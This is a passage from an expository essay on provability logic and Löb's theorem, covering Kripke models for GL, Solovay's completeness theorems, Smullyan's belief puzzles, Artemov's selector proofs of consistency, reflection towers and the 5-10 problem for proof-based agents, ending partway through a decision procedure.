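Models for GL must satisfy two conditions:

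- If v is later than w, and u is later than v, then u is later than w.
- No chain of worlds, each later than the one before, goes on for ever.

The second condition implies that no world is later than itself, since we could repeat such a world endlessly. It also implies that from any world we eventually reach a last world, one with nothing later. Every formula of the form □A, including □⊥, holds at a last world, because there is no later world where A could fail.

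Under these conditions, Löb's law is a principle of induction. Suppose that □(□p → p) holds at a world w. Then at each world later than w, if p holds at all worlds later still, p holds there too. To show that p holds at every world later than w, suppose it fails at one of them, v. Since □p → p holds at v, □p must fail at v, so p fails at some world later than v. That world is also later than w, so the same argument gives a still later world where p fails, and repeating it gives an endless chain. There are no endless chains, so p holds at every world later than w, which means that □p holds at w.

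Induction on the natural numbers has the same form. If a number has a property whenever all smaller numbers have it, then every number has it, because counterexamples cannot keep getting smaller forever. Löb's law holds in a collection of worlds, whatever truth values the letters have, if and only if the collection satisfies the two conditions above.

Consider a model with three worlds, where world 2 is later than world 1 and world 3 is later than both. Let p be ¬□⊥.

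| | □⊥ | p, that is, ¬□⊥ | □p | □p → p | □(□p → p) | □□⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | False | True | False | True | False | False |
| World 2 | False | True | False | True | False | True |
| World 3 | True | False | True | False | True | True |

No world is later than world 3, so every formula that begins with □ holds there. Hence p is false at world 3, and since □p is true, the reflection sentence □p → p is false. The only world later than world 2 is world 3, where ⊥ does not hold, so □⊥ is false at world 2 and p is true. Both p and □p → p fail at world 3, so □p and □(□p → p) are false at world 2. Since □p is false there, □p → p is true. The same failures at world 3 make □p and □(□p → p) false at world 1.

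The columns for □p and □(□p → p) are identical, as expected from the equivalence. The columns for p and □p → p are also identical, which confirms that reflection for T's consistency is equivalent to T's consistency.

Reflection fails in World 3 because p is "provable" there but false. This never actually happens for a sound T, but T cannot rule it out. The next section covers nonstandard models of arithmetic, which give such worlds a mathematical meaning. In World 2, □⊥ is false and □□⊥ is true, so the system is consistent but proves that it isn't, which resembles the situation of PA⁺.

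World 2 also shows that some reflection sentences do not follow from consistency. Reflection for □⊥ is □□⊥ → □⊥, which is false at world 2 although ¬□⊥ is true there. So GL cannot derive this reflection sentence from T's consistency.

In 1971 Krister Segerberg proved that GL is complete for these models, meaning that GL proves every formula that holds at all worlds in all of them. De Jongh and Kripke found the same result independently. Segerberg, who did not know at the time that GL was connected to arithmetic, also showed that finite trees of worlds are enough. *A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* (Maggesi and Perini Brogi, 2021) gives a completeness proof checked by the proof assistant HOL Light.

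A program can therefore decide whether GL proves a given formula by searching through trees of limited depth for a world where the formula fails. In general this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. But Arbital's *Provability logic* notes that there is a fast method for formulas without letters, such as those in the table.

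Because endless chains are banned, an infinite list of formulas can be consistent in GL even though no world satisfies all of them. Write ◇A for ¬□¬A, which means that A holds at some later world. Take the infinite list ◇p₀, □(p₀ → ◇p₁), □(p₁ → ◇p₂), and so on. Any finite part of this list can hold at a world followed by a long enough chain, but the whole list would require an endless one. GL still derives no contradiction from the list, because a derivation can use only finitely many of its members.

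### Solovay's two theorems

If GL proves a formula, PA proves all its translations. In 1976 the American logician Robert Solovay proved the converse:

**GL proves A if and only if PA proves every translation of A.**

So GL proves every general law of provability that its language can express and that PA can prove. To show this, Solovay found, for each formula A that GL does not prove, a translation of A that PA does not prove. By Segerberg's result, A fails at the first world of some finite tree. Solovay added a starting point before the tree and defined a computable function that moves through the worlds while going through the proofs of PA in order. When the function reaches a proof that it will not come to rest at a world w, and w is later than its present position, it moves to w. This definition refers to the function being defined, which the fixed-point lemma allows. Each letter p translates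 to "the function comes to rest at a world where p holds", and Solovay showed that PA does not prove the resulting translation of A.

If PA is sound, the function never leaves its starting point. If it did leave, it would eventually stop at another world, because the tree is finite. But it moves to a world only if PA has proved that it will not stop there, so PA would have proved something false.

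Solovay's theorem lets us derive facts about arithmetic from small models. Take a world with two later worlds, and let p hold at one of them and fail at the other. Then both □p and □¬p fail at the first world, so GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p. By the theorem, there is an arithmetical sentence for which PA does not prove "PA proves this sentence or its negation". PA can neither prove nor refute that sentence, because if it did either, it could also prove that it had, and this gives another way to derive Gödel's first theorem.

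Solovay's second theorem concerns the laws that are true, whether or not PA can prove them. GLS is the logic whose axioms are all theorems of GL and all formulas □A → A. Its only rule is modus ponens.

**GLS proves A if and only if every translation of A is true.**

GL captures what PA proves about provability in general, and GLS captures what is true of it. Löb's law and the equivalence □p ↔ □(□p → p) belong to both. The formula □p → p belongs only to GLS, as do ¬□⊥ and ¬□□⊥, which translate to "PA is consistent" and "PA does not prove that it is inconsistent". The formula p → □p belongs to neither, since some true sentences have no proof. GLS also reduces to GL, since GLS proves A exactly when GL proves that the reflection formulas □B → B, one for each subformula □B of A, together imply A.

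GLS has to do without GL's rule "from A, infer □A". With this rule, it would be inconsistent:

1. □⊥ → ⊥, an axiom of GLS.
2. □(□⊥ → ⊥), from line 1 by the rule.
3. □⊥, from line 2 by Löb's law.
4. ⊥, from lines 1 and 3.

Line 1 is true when □ stands for provability in PA, but line 2 is false because it means that PA proves its own consistency. We therefore can't infer from the truth of reflection that PA proves it.

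In 1991 de Jongh and others showed that Solovay's first theorem holds not just for PA but for any system T that includes a fairly weak arithmetic and proves no false sentence of the form "some number passes this mechanical test". PA⁺ doesn't meet this condition, and it proves □⊥, where □ means provability in PA⁺, while GL does not. Everything GL proves is still a law for PA⁺. Because GL fits so many systems, it cannot express the differences between them. In 1986 Valery Vardanyan showed that once formulas can include "for all" and "there is", no reasonable list of axioms yields exactly the laws of provability that PA can prove.

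### Smullyan's modest reasoners

The logician Raymond Smullyan restated these results as facts about believers in *Forever Undecided* (1987). Let Bp mean that a certain reasoner believes p, or will sooner or later. A reasoner of type 1 believes all tautologies, and believes q whenever he believes p and p → q. A reasoner of type 4 also believes that if he believes p and p → q, he will believe q. Whenever he believes p, he also believes Bp, and he believes that he does this. These three added properties match the three derivability conditions.

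Smullyan calls a reasoner conceited if he believes Bp → p for every p, and so believes that he is never wrong. A modest reasoner believes Bp → p only when he believes p. In these terms, Löb's theorem is that a reasoner of type 4 is modest if, for every q, there is some k such that he believes k ↔ (Bk → q). This condition plays the role of the fixed-point lemma.

Smullyan's puzzles take place on an island where knights make only true statements and knaves only false ones. When a native makes a statement, the visitor can conclude that the statement and "the native is a knight" are either both true or both false. So a native can provide a fixed point by talking about what the visitor will believe.

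In one puzzle, a reasoner of type 4 comes to the island for a cure. His doctor has told him that the cure will work if he believes it will, and he believes the doctor. A native tells him: "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work." The reasoner now argues as follows:

1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe his statement, and I will also believe that I believe he is a knight. So I will believe that the cure will work.
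2. If I believe that, then the cure will work, as my doctor told me.
3. So if I believe that the native is a knight, the cure will work. He said exactly this, so he is a knight.
4. Now I believe that he is a knight. So the cure will work.

The theorem guarantees only that the reasoner will believe the cure will work. As Smullyan points out, it will work if the doctor was right. If the doctor was wrong, the reasoner's belief may be false even though the logic behind it is valid.

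A conceited reasoner gets into trouble even if he is only of type 1. Suppose a native tells him, "You will never believe I'm a knight." The reasoner argues that if the native is a knave, the statement is false, so he will come to believe that the native is a knight. Since he believes he is never wrong, he infers that the native would then be a knight, which is a contradiction. He concludes that the native is a knight, and this makes the native's statement false. So the native is a knave, and the reasoner's belief is wrong. A reasoner who never made mistakes but did not believe this about himself could not have argued this way. The native's statement corresponds to Gödel's sentence, and the conceited reasoner accepts it because he accepts reflection for it.

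The rule "if T proves □p, then T proves p" has a version for believers. *Forever Undecided* calls a reasoner stable if he believes p whenever he believes Bp. Suppose a modest reasoner is stable and believes that he is. Then for every p he believes BBp → Bp, which is reflection for the proposition Bp. Since he is modest, he believes Bp, and since he is stable, he believes p. This holds for every p, so he believes every proposition.

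In *Open technical problem*, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch describes Löb's theorem in terms of prophecies. If agents who reason validly believe that believing a prophecy would make it come true, they will believe the prophecy. He hopes this wording will make the theorem less counterintuitive. He also challenges readers to find a proof that refers to itself as a whole, as a document can, and so avoids the strange sentence "If this sentence is provable, then p".

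Critch's wording fits the story of the cure, where the belief brings about the result. The theorem does not involve causation. The premise □p → p requires only that p is not both provable and false. It holds for 1 + 1 = 2, for example, although proving the equation does not make it true. Causation matters when p is about what an agent will do and the agent acts on what it proves, as a later section discusses.

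### The "later" operator

The puzzle about true unprovable statements in the previous section relied on the formula (□p → p) → p, which is Löb's law without its two outer boxes. It is not a law of provability, but computer scientists use a law of exactly this form:

(▷p → p) → p.

The formula ▷p (pronounced "later p") means roughly that p will hold one step from now. The law belongs to guarded recursion, which ensures that programs that refer to themselves are well defined. For example, we can define an infinite list of zeros as a zero followed by the list itself. This works because the program needs the rest of the list only after it has produced the first zero. Similarly, the law lets us prove p if we can prove it assuming that p will hold one step later. nLab's *Löb's theorem* notes that ▷ typically satisfies p → ▷p, whereas provability does not satisfy p → □p.

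Visser and Litak (2024), in *Lewis and Brouwer Meet Strong Löb*, show that the law without outer boxes, (□p → p) → p, is equivalent to Löb's law together with p → □p. To derive the stronger law from these two, suppose □p → p. The principle p → □p gives □(□p → p), Löb's law then gives □p, and the supposition gives p. To derive p → □p from the stronger law, suppose p, and let q be "p and □p". Then □q → q holds, because □q implies □p and we already have p. The stronger law gives q, and therefore □p.

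In classical logic the stronger law is useless. When p is ⊥, it becomes ¬¬□⊥. Cancelling the two negations leaves □⊥, from which □p follows for every p. Guarded recursion avoids this by using constructive logic, which does not in general allow us to infer A from ¬¬A.

A simple model of this is a computation that passes through stages n, n − 1 and so on down to 0, where each number counts the steps left. Once a proposition holds at a stage, it holds at all later stages. An implication holds at a stage if, from then on, its second part holds whenever its first part does. Let ▷p hold at a stage if p holds at the next one, and let it always hold at stage 0, which has no next stage. If ▷p → p holds at stage n, then p holds at stage 0, hence at stage 1, and so on up to n. This is the same induction as in the models for GL. The proposition ▷⊥ holds only at stage 0, so it is not a law, but its double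 negation holds at every stage because every computation eventually reaches stage 0.

In this model, p → ▷p holds because a proposition that is true now stays true over time. The same implication can fail for provability in T, because a sentence can be true at one of GL's worlds and false at a later one, as T's consistency is in the three-world example.

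## What a system can and cannot trust about its own proofs

### Nonstandard proofs

If T is sound, the reflection sentence □p → p is true for every p, but T proves that sentence only when T also proves p. A true sentence can be unprovable in T because T's axioms also hold in structures other than the natural numbers, and T proves only what holds in every structure that satisfies its axioms.

The numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with ordinary addition and multiplication, form the standard model of PA. We can build a different model by adding to PA a new name c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. The ordinary numbers satisfy PA and any finite number of the new axioms if c names a large enough number. By the compactness theorem for first-order logic, a set of axioms has a model whenever every finite part of it has one. So PA and all the new axioms together have a model, in which c names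 an object larger than every ordinary number, called a nonstandard number.

No formula of PA is true of exactly the standard numbers in such a model. Such a formula would be true of 0 and, whenever it was true of a number, true of the next, so by induction it would be true of every number in the model, including c. The words "there is a number" at the start of □p therefore cover nonstandard numbers in any model that has them.

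Suppose T does not prove p. By Löb's theorem it does not prove □p → p either, so we can add □p and ¬p to T without contradiction. Every consistent set of axioms has a model, so T has a model M in which □p is true and p is false. Some object in M satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of p". This object must be nonstandard, because p has no proof in T and, for each standard number, T proves by calculation that the number does not code one. Within M, the object has all the properties of a code for a finite list of formulas, each of them an axiom or a consequence of earlier ones. Viewed from outside M, the list has infinitely many lines or contains infinitely long formulas, so it is not a proof.

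When p is ⊥, M contains a nonstandard "proof" of 0 = 1, which Artemov (2026) calls Gödel's "monster" in *Provability of Consistency*. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* gives a direct construction. It starts with a consistent theory T and adds □⊥, which keeps the theory consistent because T does not prove ¬□⊥. It then adds, for each standard n, the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". T already proves all these sentences, so the result is still consistent and has a model. In that model, each of these sentences is true, but the general claim that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 is false.

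The last worlds in the diagrams for GL represent models of this kind, where □⊥ is true and every sentence is "provable". These models are also the models of PA⁺, which is PA plus the axiom "PA proves 0 = 1". PA⁺ can consistently prove that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1, while also proving that each of 0, 1, 2 and so on does not, because its models contain numbers beyond these.

### A proof in hand

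T can prove a form of reflection that concerns one proof at a time. Write n:p for "n codes a proof of p". For each particular number n and each sentence p, T proves

n:p → p.

There are two cases:

- If n codes a proof of p, then T proves p, and n:p → p follows trivially.
- If n does not code a proof of p, then T verifies this by calculation, and the implication holds because its first part is false.

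Logicians call this explicit reflection. According to *Non-Compact Proofs* (Artemov, 2025), Gödel noticed it in a 1938 lecture that remained unpublished until 1995. By then Artemov and Thomas Strassen had found it independently.

Suppose another machine sends the agent from the first section a number n, with the claim that n codes a proof that opening the valve is safe. The agent can prove that if the claim is right, then opening the valve is safe. But to find out whether the claim is right, it has to check n line by line, and after a successful check it has the proof itself. Explicit reflection therefore lets the agent use any proof it can inspect, but not accept a proof unseen.

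If T is sound, then for each number n, T proves "if n codes a proof of □p, then p", a result that Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, attributes to Elena Nogina. If n codes a proof of □p, soundness makes □p true, so T proves p and therefore the conditional. If n does not code such a proof, T can verify this by calculation, which also proves the conditional. So T can infer p from any given proof that p is provable.

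The instances of explicit reflection do not add up to reflection. Compare three claims about an arbitrary sentence p:

- For each n, T proves n:p → p. This always holds.
- T proves "for every x, T proves x:p → p". This always holds too, because T can carry out the argument from the two cases.
- T proves "for every x, x:p → p". This holds only when T proves p.

The sentence "for every x, if x codes a proof of p, then p" is logically equivalent to "if some x codes a proof of p, then p", which is □p → p. T proves that every instance of the general sentence is provable in T. To derive all the instances within a single proof, T would have to infer each one from its provability, and that inference is again reflection. In the model M, the nonstandard code of a "proof" of p is a counterexample to the general sentence.

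### The logic of proofs

In the 1990s, Artemov built a logic on explicit reflection. In place of □p, his logic of proofs has formulas t:p, where t is a term for a particular proof of p. One operation on terms combines a proof of p → q with a proof of p to give a proof of q. Another turns t into a proof that t proves p. The formula t:p → p is an axiom, and it does not make the logic inconsistent.

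The logic answers a question that Gödel left open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel translated constructive logic into the modal logic S4 in 1933 and briefly mentioned that provability can be viewed as a modal operator. But S4 has □p → p as an axiom and lets us put □ in front of any theorem. If □ means provability in T, S4 therefore yields □(□⊥ → ⊥), which claims that T proves its own consistency. The trouble is that □ means only that some proof exists, and that proof could be nonstandard. Replacing each □ in a theorem of S4 with a suitable proof term avoids this problem, because the term stands for a specific proof.

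### Finite parts of PA

PA can also prove reflection for any fixed, finite selection W of its own axioms. If □_W p means that W proves p, then PA proves □_W p → p for every p, including those that PA cannot prove. In particular, PA proves that W is consistent. Andrzej Mostowski published this consistency result in 1952.

The proof uses partial definitions of truth. No formula defines truth for all of arithmetic, by Tarski's theorem, but for each n a formula Tr_n defines truth for sentences of complexity up to n, measured by how often "for all" and "there is" alternate. PA proves that Tr_n behaves as truth should for these sentences. Any derivation from W can be rearranged in a standard way so that all its formulas stay below some level n that depends only on W and the conclusion. The axioms in W satisfy Tr_n and the rules of inference preserve this property, so by induction on the length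 of the derivation, every line satisfies Tr_n. PA proves that 0 = 1 does not satisfy Tr_n, so the derivation does not end in 0 = 1.

Löb's theorem does not apply here, because the proving system is stronger than the one it describes. A PA-proof of p does not show that W proves p, so D1 fails for □_W. This also means that no finite set of axioms is equivalent to PA, because if W were equivalent to PA, W could prove its own consistency.

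For each n, PA proves the sentence "the first n axioms of PA are consistent", but it does not prove the single sentence "every finite part of PA is consistent". If it did, it could prove its own consistency, because it can already prove that every PA-proof uses only finitely many axioms. As n grows, the proofs of the separate sentences use more and more induction axioms, while a single proof of the general sentence could use only finitely many.

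### Does PA prove its own consistency after all?

Artemov argues that the separate sentences are enough. In a series of papers beginning with *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), he has claimed that PA can prove its own consistency. He accepts Gödel's second theorem but claims that the textbook reading of it is wrong.

Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, begins with David Hilbert, who in the 1920s had called for proofs that mathematics is consistent. Hilbert wanted an operation that, given any derivation, shows that it does not end in a contradiction, together with a proof that the operation always succeeds. Artemov infers that consistency is a series of sentences, "0 does not code a proof of ⊥", "1 does not code a proof of ⊥" and so on. To prove a series in PA, he proposes, is to give a "selector proof", which consists of

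- a selector, a program s that turns each n into a PA-proof of the nth sentence, and
- a verifier, a PA-proof that s succeeds for every n.

Mathematicians accept such proofs in other cases. For instance, we say that PA proves the principle of complete induction, although this principle is an infinite family of sentences, one for each formula. We say this because we have a recipe that produces a PA-proof of the sentence for any given formula, and the recipe plainly works.

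Artemov's selector takes a derivation D and finds a level n that covers the complexity of all its formulas. It then writes out a PA-proof that every line of D satisfies Tr_n, that 0 = 1 does not, and hence that D does not end in 0 = 1. PA can verify the whole recipe, so it proves

"for every x, s(x) codes a proof that x does not code a proof of ⊥".

This sentence differs from ¬□⊥, which, by Gödel's theorem, PA cannot prove. Gadsby showed that if all the proofs s produces used axioms from one finite part W of PA, and PA could prove this, then PA could apply reflection for W and derive ¬□⊥. A selector proof of consistency must therefore use more and more axioms as x grows. Artemov calls such proofs non-compact and concludes that Gödel's theorem rules out only compact ones.

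He also argues that ¬□⊥ was never the right formalisation of consistency, because its "for every x" also covers nonstandard numbers, while consistency concerns only real derivations. The same objection would apply to "for every x and y, x + y = y + x". In a nonstandard model it covers nonstandard numbers too, and we still take it to express the ordinary law of addition. If we read the variables as ranging over the natural numbers, ¬□⊥ is true exactly when PA is consistent.

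Other objections came up on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics in 2019. Chow remarked in *Forward* (2019) that logicians had long known how to prove the consistency of arbitrarily large parts of PA inside PA, and saw no new philosophical insight in the proposal. The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck objected that the argument needs a different truth definition for each level of complexity, and so amounts to a schema for proofs. Popescu had thought the argument could be formalised in PA, but accepted the correction in *Provability of Consistency* (2019). Heck added that if schematic proofs count as proofs, Hilbert would need a proof that the system with schematic proofs is consistent.

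A week later Heck granted that PA does prove "for every x, PA proves that x does not code a proof of ⊥", but raised the more damaging point that the corresponding sentence is provable for practically any system, consistent or not. Let T be any system with a little arithmetic, and take a number x. If x does not code a T-proof of ⊥, T can verify this by calculation. If x does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including the falsehood that x does not. Either way, T proves that x does not code a T-proof of ⊥. A modest fragment of PA can carry out this argument, even when T is PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1.

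Artemov replied in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019) that this was a misunderstanding, since he had discussed that notion only to contrast it with his own. In later papers, he explains that the two-case argument also yields a selector, but in the second case its output is a "fake proof", which derives the desired sentence from the contradiction it is supposed to exclude. His own selector gives a reason why D cannot end in 0 = 1. He concedes that telling the two apart takes informal judgement, but replies that defenders of the usual view also need such judgement when they reject Rosser's consistency statement and accept ¬□⊥.

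T has a selector proof of the consistency of a system W if and only if T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent", a result that Gadsby credits to the logician Ignjatović. This condition is trivial when W is T, so T has a selector proof of its own consistency. The result also implies that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + ¬□⊥, as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire had noticed independently in 2019. PA does have selector proofs of consistency for some systems properly stronger than itself. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* extends the construction to other theories, including the set theory ZF, and concludes that its interest lies in the computational content of consistency and not in any challenge to Gödel.

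Artemov claims in his latest paper that the result removes a perceived barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI. The result changes very little for an agent that acts only on theorems, because by Artemov's own account selector proofs add no new theorems to PA. The agent could already prove, for each number, that the number does not code a proof of ⊥. By Löb's theorem, it still cannot prove □p → p unless it can prove p.

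### Adding trust as an axiom

People who believe that PA is sound can add this belief to PA as axioms. Let PA* be PA together with the axiom □p → p for every sentence p in the language of PA, where □ means provability in PA. If PA is sound, these axioms are true, so PA* is sound too. PA* is stronger than PA because the axiom □⊥ → ⊥ lets it prove that PA is consistent.

Adding only the weaker axiom ¬□⊥ to PA is enough to prove that if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true. If PA proved the conjecture and some even number were a counterexample, PA could also verify the counterexample by calculation, so PA would be inconsistent. The same argument works for any sentence of the form "every number passes this mechanical test". Gadsby notes that reflection for all such sentences is equivalent to consistency. The axiom does not yield reflection for □⊥, as the second world of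 the three-world model showed.

A stronger principle, uniform reflection, has the form "for every x, if PA proves F(x), then F(x)". In Artemov's argument, PA proves the sentence "for every x, PA proves that x does not code a proof of ⊥". Uniform reflection would allow the step from this sentence to "no x codes a proof of ⊥", which is ¬□⊥.

The axioms of PA* express trust in PA and are silent about proofs that use these axioms themselves. One might try to close the gap with a system S that contains PA and has the axiom □p → p for every p, where □ now means provability in S. We can write S down, since a program that lists axioms can refer to its own code. But S is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem it proves every p for which it proves □p → p, and it has that as an axiom for all p. A direct derivation uses Gödel's sentence for S, for which S proves G ↔ ¬□G:

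1. □G → G, an axiom of S.
2. □G → ¬□G, from line 1 and the fixed point.
3. ¬□G, from line 2.
4. G, from line 3 and the fixed point.
5. □G, from line 4 by D1.
6. ⊥, from lines 3 and 5.

Yudkowsky summarises Löb's theorem as showing that a mathematical system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent. Deriving this inconsistency requires fewer assumptions than proving Löb's theorem, since it doesn't use the derivability conditions D2 or D3.

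In PA* the first four lines are valid when □ means provability in PA and G is Gödel's sentence for PA. PA* therefore proves G, which PA cannot. Line 5 fails because D1 gives □G only if G is a theorem of PA. So whether an axiom of trust is harmless or makes the system inconsistent depends on whether its box refers to the old system or to the new one that includes the axiom.

### Towers of theories

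PA* does not prove reflection for itself, but we can add that in a further step, and then repeat the process. With consistency in place of reflection, the tower looks like this:

- PA₀ is PA.
- PAₙ₊₁ is PAₙ with the axiom "PAₙ is consistent".
- PA^ω contains the axioms of all the PAₙ.

If PA is sound, so is every system in the tower. PA^ω proves the consistency of each PAₙ, but not its own.

In 2021 Moshe Vardi asked Artemov what is wrong with the following proof in PA^ω that PA^ω is consistent. Any derivation in PA^ω uses finitely many axioms, so it belongs to some PAₙ. PA^ω has the axiom that PAₙ is consistent, so the derivation does not end in ⊥. Artemov answered that this is a perfectly good selector proof, and he hopes such proofs will make it unnecessary to keep extending these towers of theories. But the sentence "PA^ω is consistent" remains unprovable in PA^ω, so a reasoner that needs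 it as a theorem must move to a stronger theory.

We can also add the consistency of PA^ω as an axiom and continue from there. Alan Turing studied such towers in 1939 and found that they seem to prove a surprising amount. Every true sentence of the form "every number passes this mechanical test" has a proof at the first step after a suitable version of PA^ω.

The trick, slightly simplified, works for Goldbach's conjecture as follows. A program lists axioms while it tests even numbers. As long as it finds no counterexample, it lists the axioms of PA₀, PA₁, PA₂ and so on. If it finds one, it adds the axiom "the system that this program lists is consistent". Call the listed system U. The next step adds the axiom "U is consistent" to U. The new system can then prove the conjecture. If the conjecture were false, U would have its own consistency as an axiom, and by Gödel's second theorem U would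 be inconsistent, which contradicts the new axiom.

If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program never finds a counterexample, and U has exactly the axioms of PA^ω. If it is false, U is inconsistent and the new system proves the conjecture anyway. So we have no reason to trust the proof unless we already know that the conjecture is true. The information in the proof comes from the way the program describes the axioms of PA^ω, and PA itself cannot show that this description is correct.

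In 1962 Solomon Feferman added uniform reflection instead of consistency at each level and showed that suitable towers prove every true sentence of arithmetic. But beyond the first infinite stage, many different programs can describe each level, and no algorithm can pick out the sound ones. A reasoner can therefore climb only as far as it has descriptions it trusts, and it cannot get that trust from the tower itself.

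### Knowledge and belief

The six-line derivation works for any notion that behaves like □ in S. In 1960 the philosophers David Kaplan and Richard Montague found a version for knowledge while studying the surprise examination puzzle, in which a teacher tells students they will have a test on a day they cannot know in advance. Their result is called the knower paradox. A common form uses the sentence k, "Nobody knows that k is true."

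Let k be the sentence "Nobody knows k." Suppose somebody knows k. What people know is true, so k is true, and nobody knows it. This is a contradiction, so nobody knows k, and k is therefore true. We have proved k from a principle that we know, so we know k, which contradicts what we proved.

The argument assumes that known sentences are true, and that someone knows this principle and what follows from it. In a 1963 paper, Montague used a general rule, that whatever we can prove is known, to show that treating necessity as a property of sentences leads to the same problem.

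Philosophers, economists and computer scientists usually describe knowledge with modal logics that contain all these assumptions. Write Kp for "the agent knows p" and Bp for "the agent believes p". In each of the following logics the agent knows or believes all theorems and draws all logical conclusions:

| Logic | Further axioms |
|---|---|
| S5, for knowledge | Kp → p, and ¬Kp → K¬Kp |
| S4, for knowledge | Kp → p, and Kp → KKp |
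| KD45, for belief | ¬B⊥, Bp → BBp, and ¬Bp → B¬Bp |

Seth Ahrenbach argues in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that all three fail once an agent can reason about self-referential sentences. The principle Kp → KKp, which S5 proves from its axioms, corresponds to D3. Given a sentence like ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem, the theorem therefore applies to K, and since Kp → p is an axiom, the agent knows every p. Belief in KD45 also fails, although beliefs may be false there. The axiom ¬B⊥ is equivalent to B⊥ → ⊥, and the agent believes all theorems, so the derivation that makes GLS inconsistent with GL's second rule also works with B in place of □. An agent that satisfies the other conditions and believes its own beliefs are consistent therefore believes a contradiction.

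A defender of these logics can correctly reply that they never contained such sentences. In S5, K is an operator like "not", and nothing guarantees a sentence k equivalent to ¬Kk. S5 is consistent, since it has a model with a single world. Ahrenbach anticipates this reply and answers that people understand self-referential sentences, and that a logic for human-like agents should allow for them. He adds that many of these logics already contain fixed points in their treatment of common knowledge, since "p is common knowledge" is equivalent to "p is true, and everybody knows that p is common knowledge".

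The example of common knowledge does not support his conclusion. In that example, the self-referential sentence appears inside "knows" without negation. Ordinary possible-worlds models contain fixed points of that kind, but no model in which Kp → p holds everywhere contains a fixed point k ↔ ¬Kk. A logic can therefore have the harmless fixed points without the harmful ones. His other point is stronger, at least for agents that store what they know as sentences and can do arithmetic. For them, the fixed-point lemma guarantees that k exists, whether or not the logic's designer wanted it, so the usual axioms cannot all hold.

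Ahrenbach proposes two replacement logics that keep Kp → p and the consistency of belief but drop Kp → KKp and Bp → BBp, which blocks the proof of Löb's theorem. In the logic of "reasonable" belief, an agent believes p only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows p. The logic of "supported" belief has a weaker condition, that the agent's knowledge doesn't rule this out. A condition stronger than either, that the agent believes it knows whatever it believes, would restore Bp → BBp.

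These changes do not remove the paradox. Both logics retain Kp → p and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. If we add a sentence k with k ↔ ¬Kk, the six lines above still produce a contradiction with K in place of □, because they never use Kp → KKp. The replacements avoid Löb's theorem for knowledge but not Kaplan and Montague's simpler argument. Ahrenbach uses possible-worlds models to prove that Löb's theorem fails in these logics, and those models contain no such k.

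Everything an agent knows can still be true, provided that the agent does not know this in general. We would keep Kp → p as a description of the agent but drop the rule that makes the agent know it. GLS, the logic of what is true about provability in PA, has □p → p as an axiom but no rule for putting □ in front of theorems. Ahrenbach considers only the more drastic step of abandoning Kp → p, and declines to defend it because it goes against the history of Western thought about knowledge.

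### Other proof predicates and weaker systems

A system T can prove that it is consistent if we change what counts as a proof. Under Rosser's definition, for example, a proof of p counts only if no refutation of p has a smaller code. T has a proof of 0 ≠ 1 with some code m, so no proof of 0 = 1 with a code above m counts. If T is consistent, it can verify by calculation that none of the finitely many codes below m belongs to a proof of 0 = 1. T therefore proves that 0 = 1 has no Rosser proof.

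Heck points out that this means little, because even a very weak arithmetic proves the Rosser consistency of many inconsistent systems. The proof only requires that a proof of 0 ≠ 1 come before the first proof of 0 = 1. Rosser's formula satisfies D1 for a consistent T, but it cannot satisfy both D2 and D3, or Gödel's second theorem would apply to it. Which of the two fails depends on the order of the proofs. Toshiyasu Arai showed in 1990 that some versions satisfy D2 and others D3.

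Feferman's formula, from 1960, gives up D3. Under it, a proof counts only if the axioms of PA, up to the last one the proof uses, are consistent. PA can easily prove that no proof of ⊥ counts. D1 holds because PA proves the consistency of each of its finite parts. D2 holds because any two proofs that count use initial stretches of the same list of axioms, and the longer stretch is consistent and sufficient for both. D3 would require PA to prove that whenever an initial stretch is consistent, PA proves that it is. For ordinary provability, the corresponding step is a calculation, but no calculation can establish that a set of axioms will never lead to a contradiction. If PA is consistent, Feferman's formula is true of exactly the theorems of PA, but PA cannot prove this equivalence.

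The six-line derivation shows that, for any reading of "provable" that satisfies D1, a consistent T cannot prove "if p is provable, then p" for every p. Both formulas satisfy D1, so neither gives T reflection for every p. A reasoner that adopts one of them can prove a statement that resembles its own consistency but still cannot trust its proofs in general.

The American computer scientist Dan Willard changed the system instead. His self-verifying systems, developed from the 1990s onwards, are consistent and have an axiom that asserts their own consistency. They are too weak to be an instance of T. They treat multiplication as a relation between three numbers and cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. The usual proofs of D2 and D3 combine and copy codes, which produces much larger numbers, and Willard's systems cannot carry out these proofs because they cannot prove that those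 numbers exist. In his best-known systems, the consistency axiom also covers only a restricted form of proof, without modus ponens as a rule, so D2 no longer follows simply from joining two proofs. A reasoner using such a system could rely on its own consistency in this sense, but it could not prove that every number has a square.

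## When a proof about an agent's own choice makes itself true

If an agent acts on what it proves, its search for proofs helps cause its action, so a sentence about that action can be true because the agent proved it.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* gives a simple example. An agent can do something fatal or drink coffee. If it can prove that it will do the fatal thing, it does so. Otherwise, it drinks coffee. Let p be "the agent does the fatal thing". T can describe the agent's program, so T proves that if p is provable, the agent will find a proof and p will be true. This is □p → p, so by Löb's theorem T proves p, and the agent dies. The agent does the fatal thing only if p is provable, so p is equivalent to its own provability, like Henkin's sentence.

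The agent acts as it does because of the proof, but the proof does not make a false sentence true, and it contains no information about whether the action is a good idea.

### Choosing by proof

A more sensible agent compares payoffs. Let A be the action the agent takes and U the payoff it receives. A proof-based decision procedure has two steps:

1. For each available action a, search for a proof in T of a sentence of the form A = a → U = u ("if I do a, the payoff is u").
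2. Take the action with the highest proved payoff.

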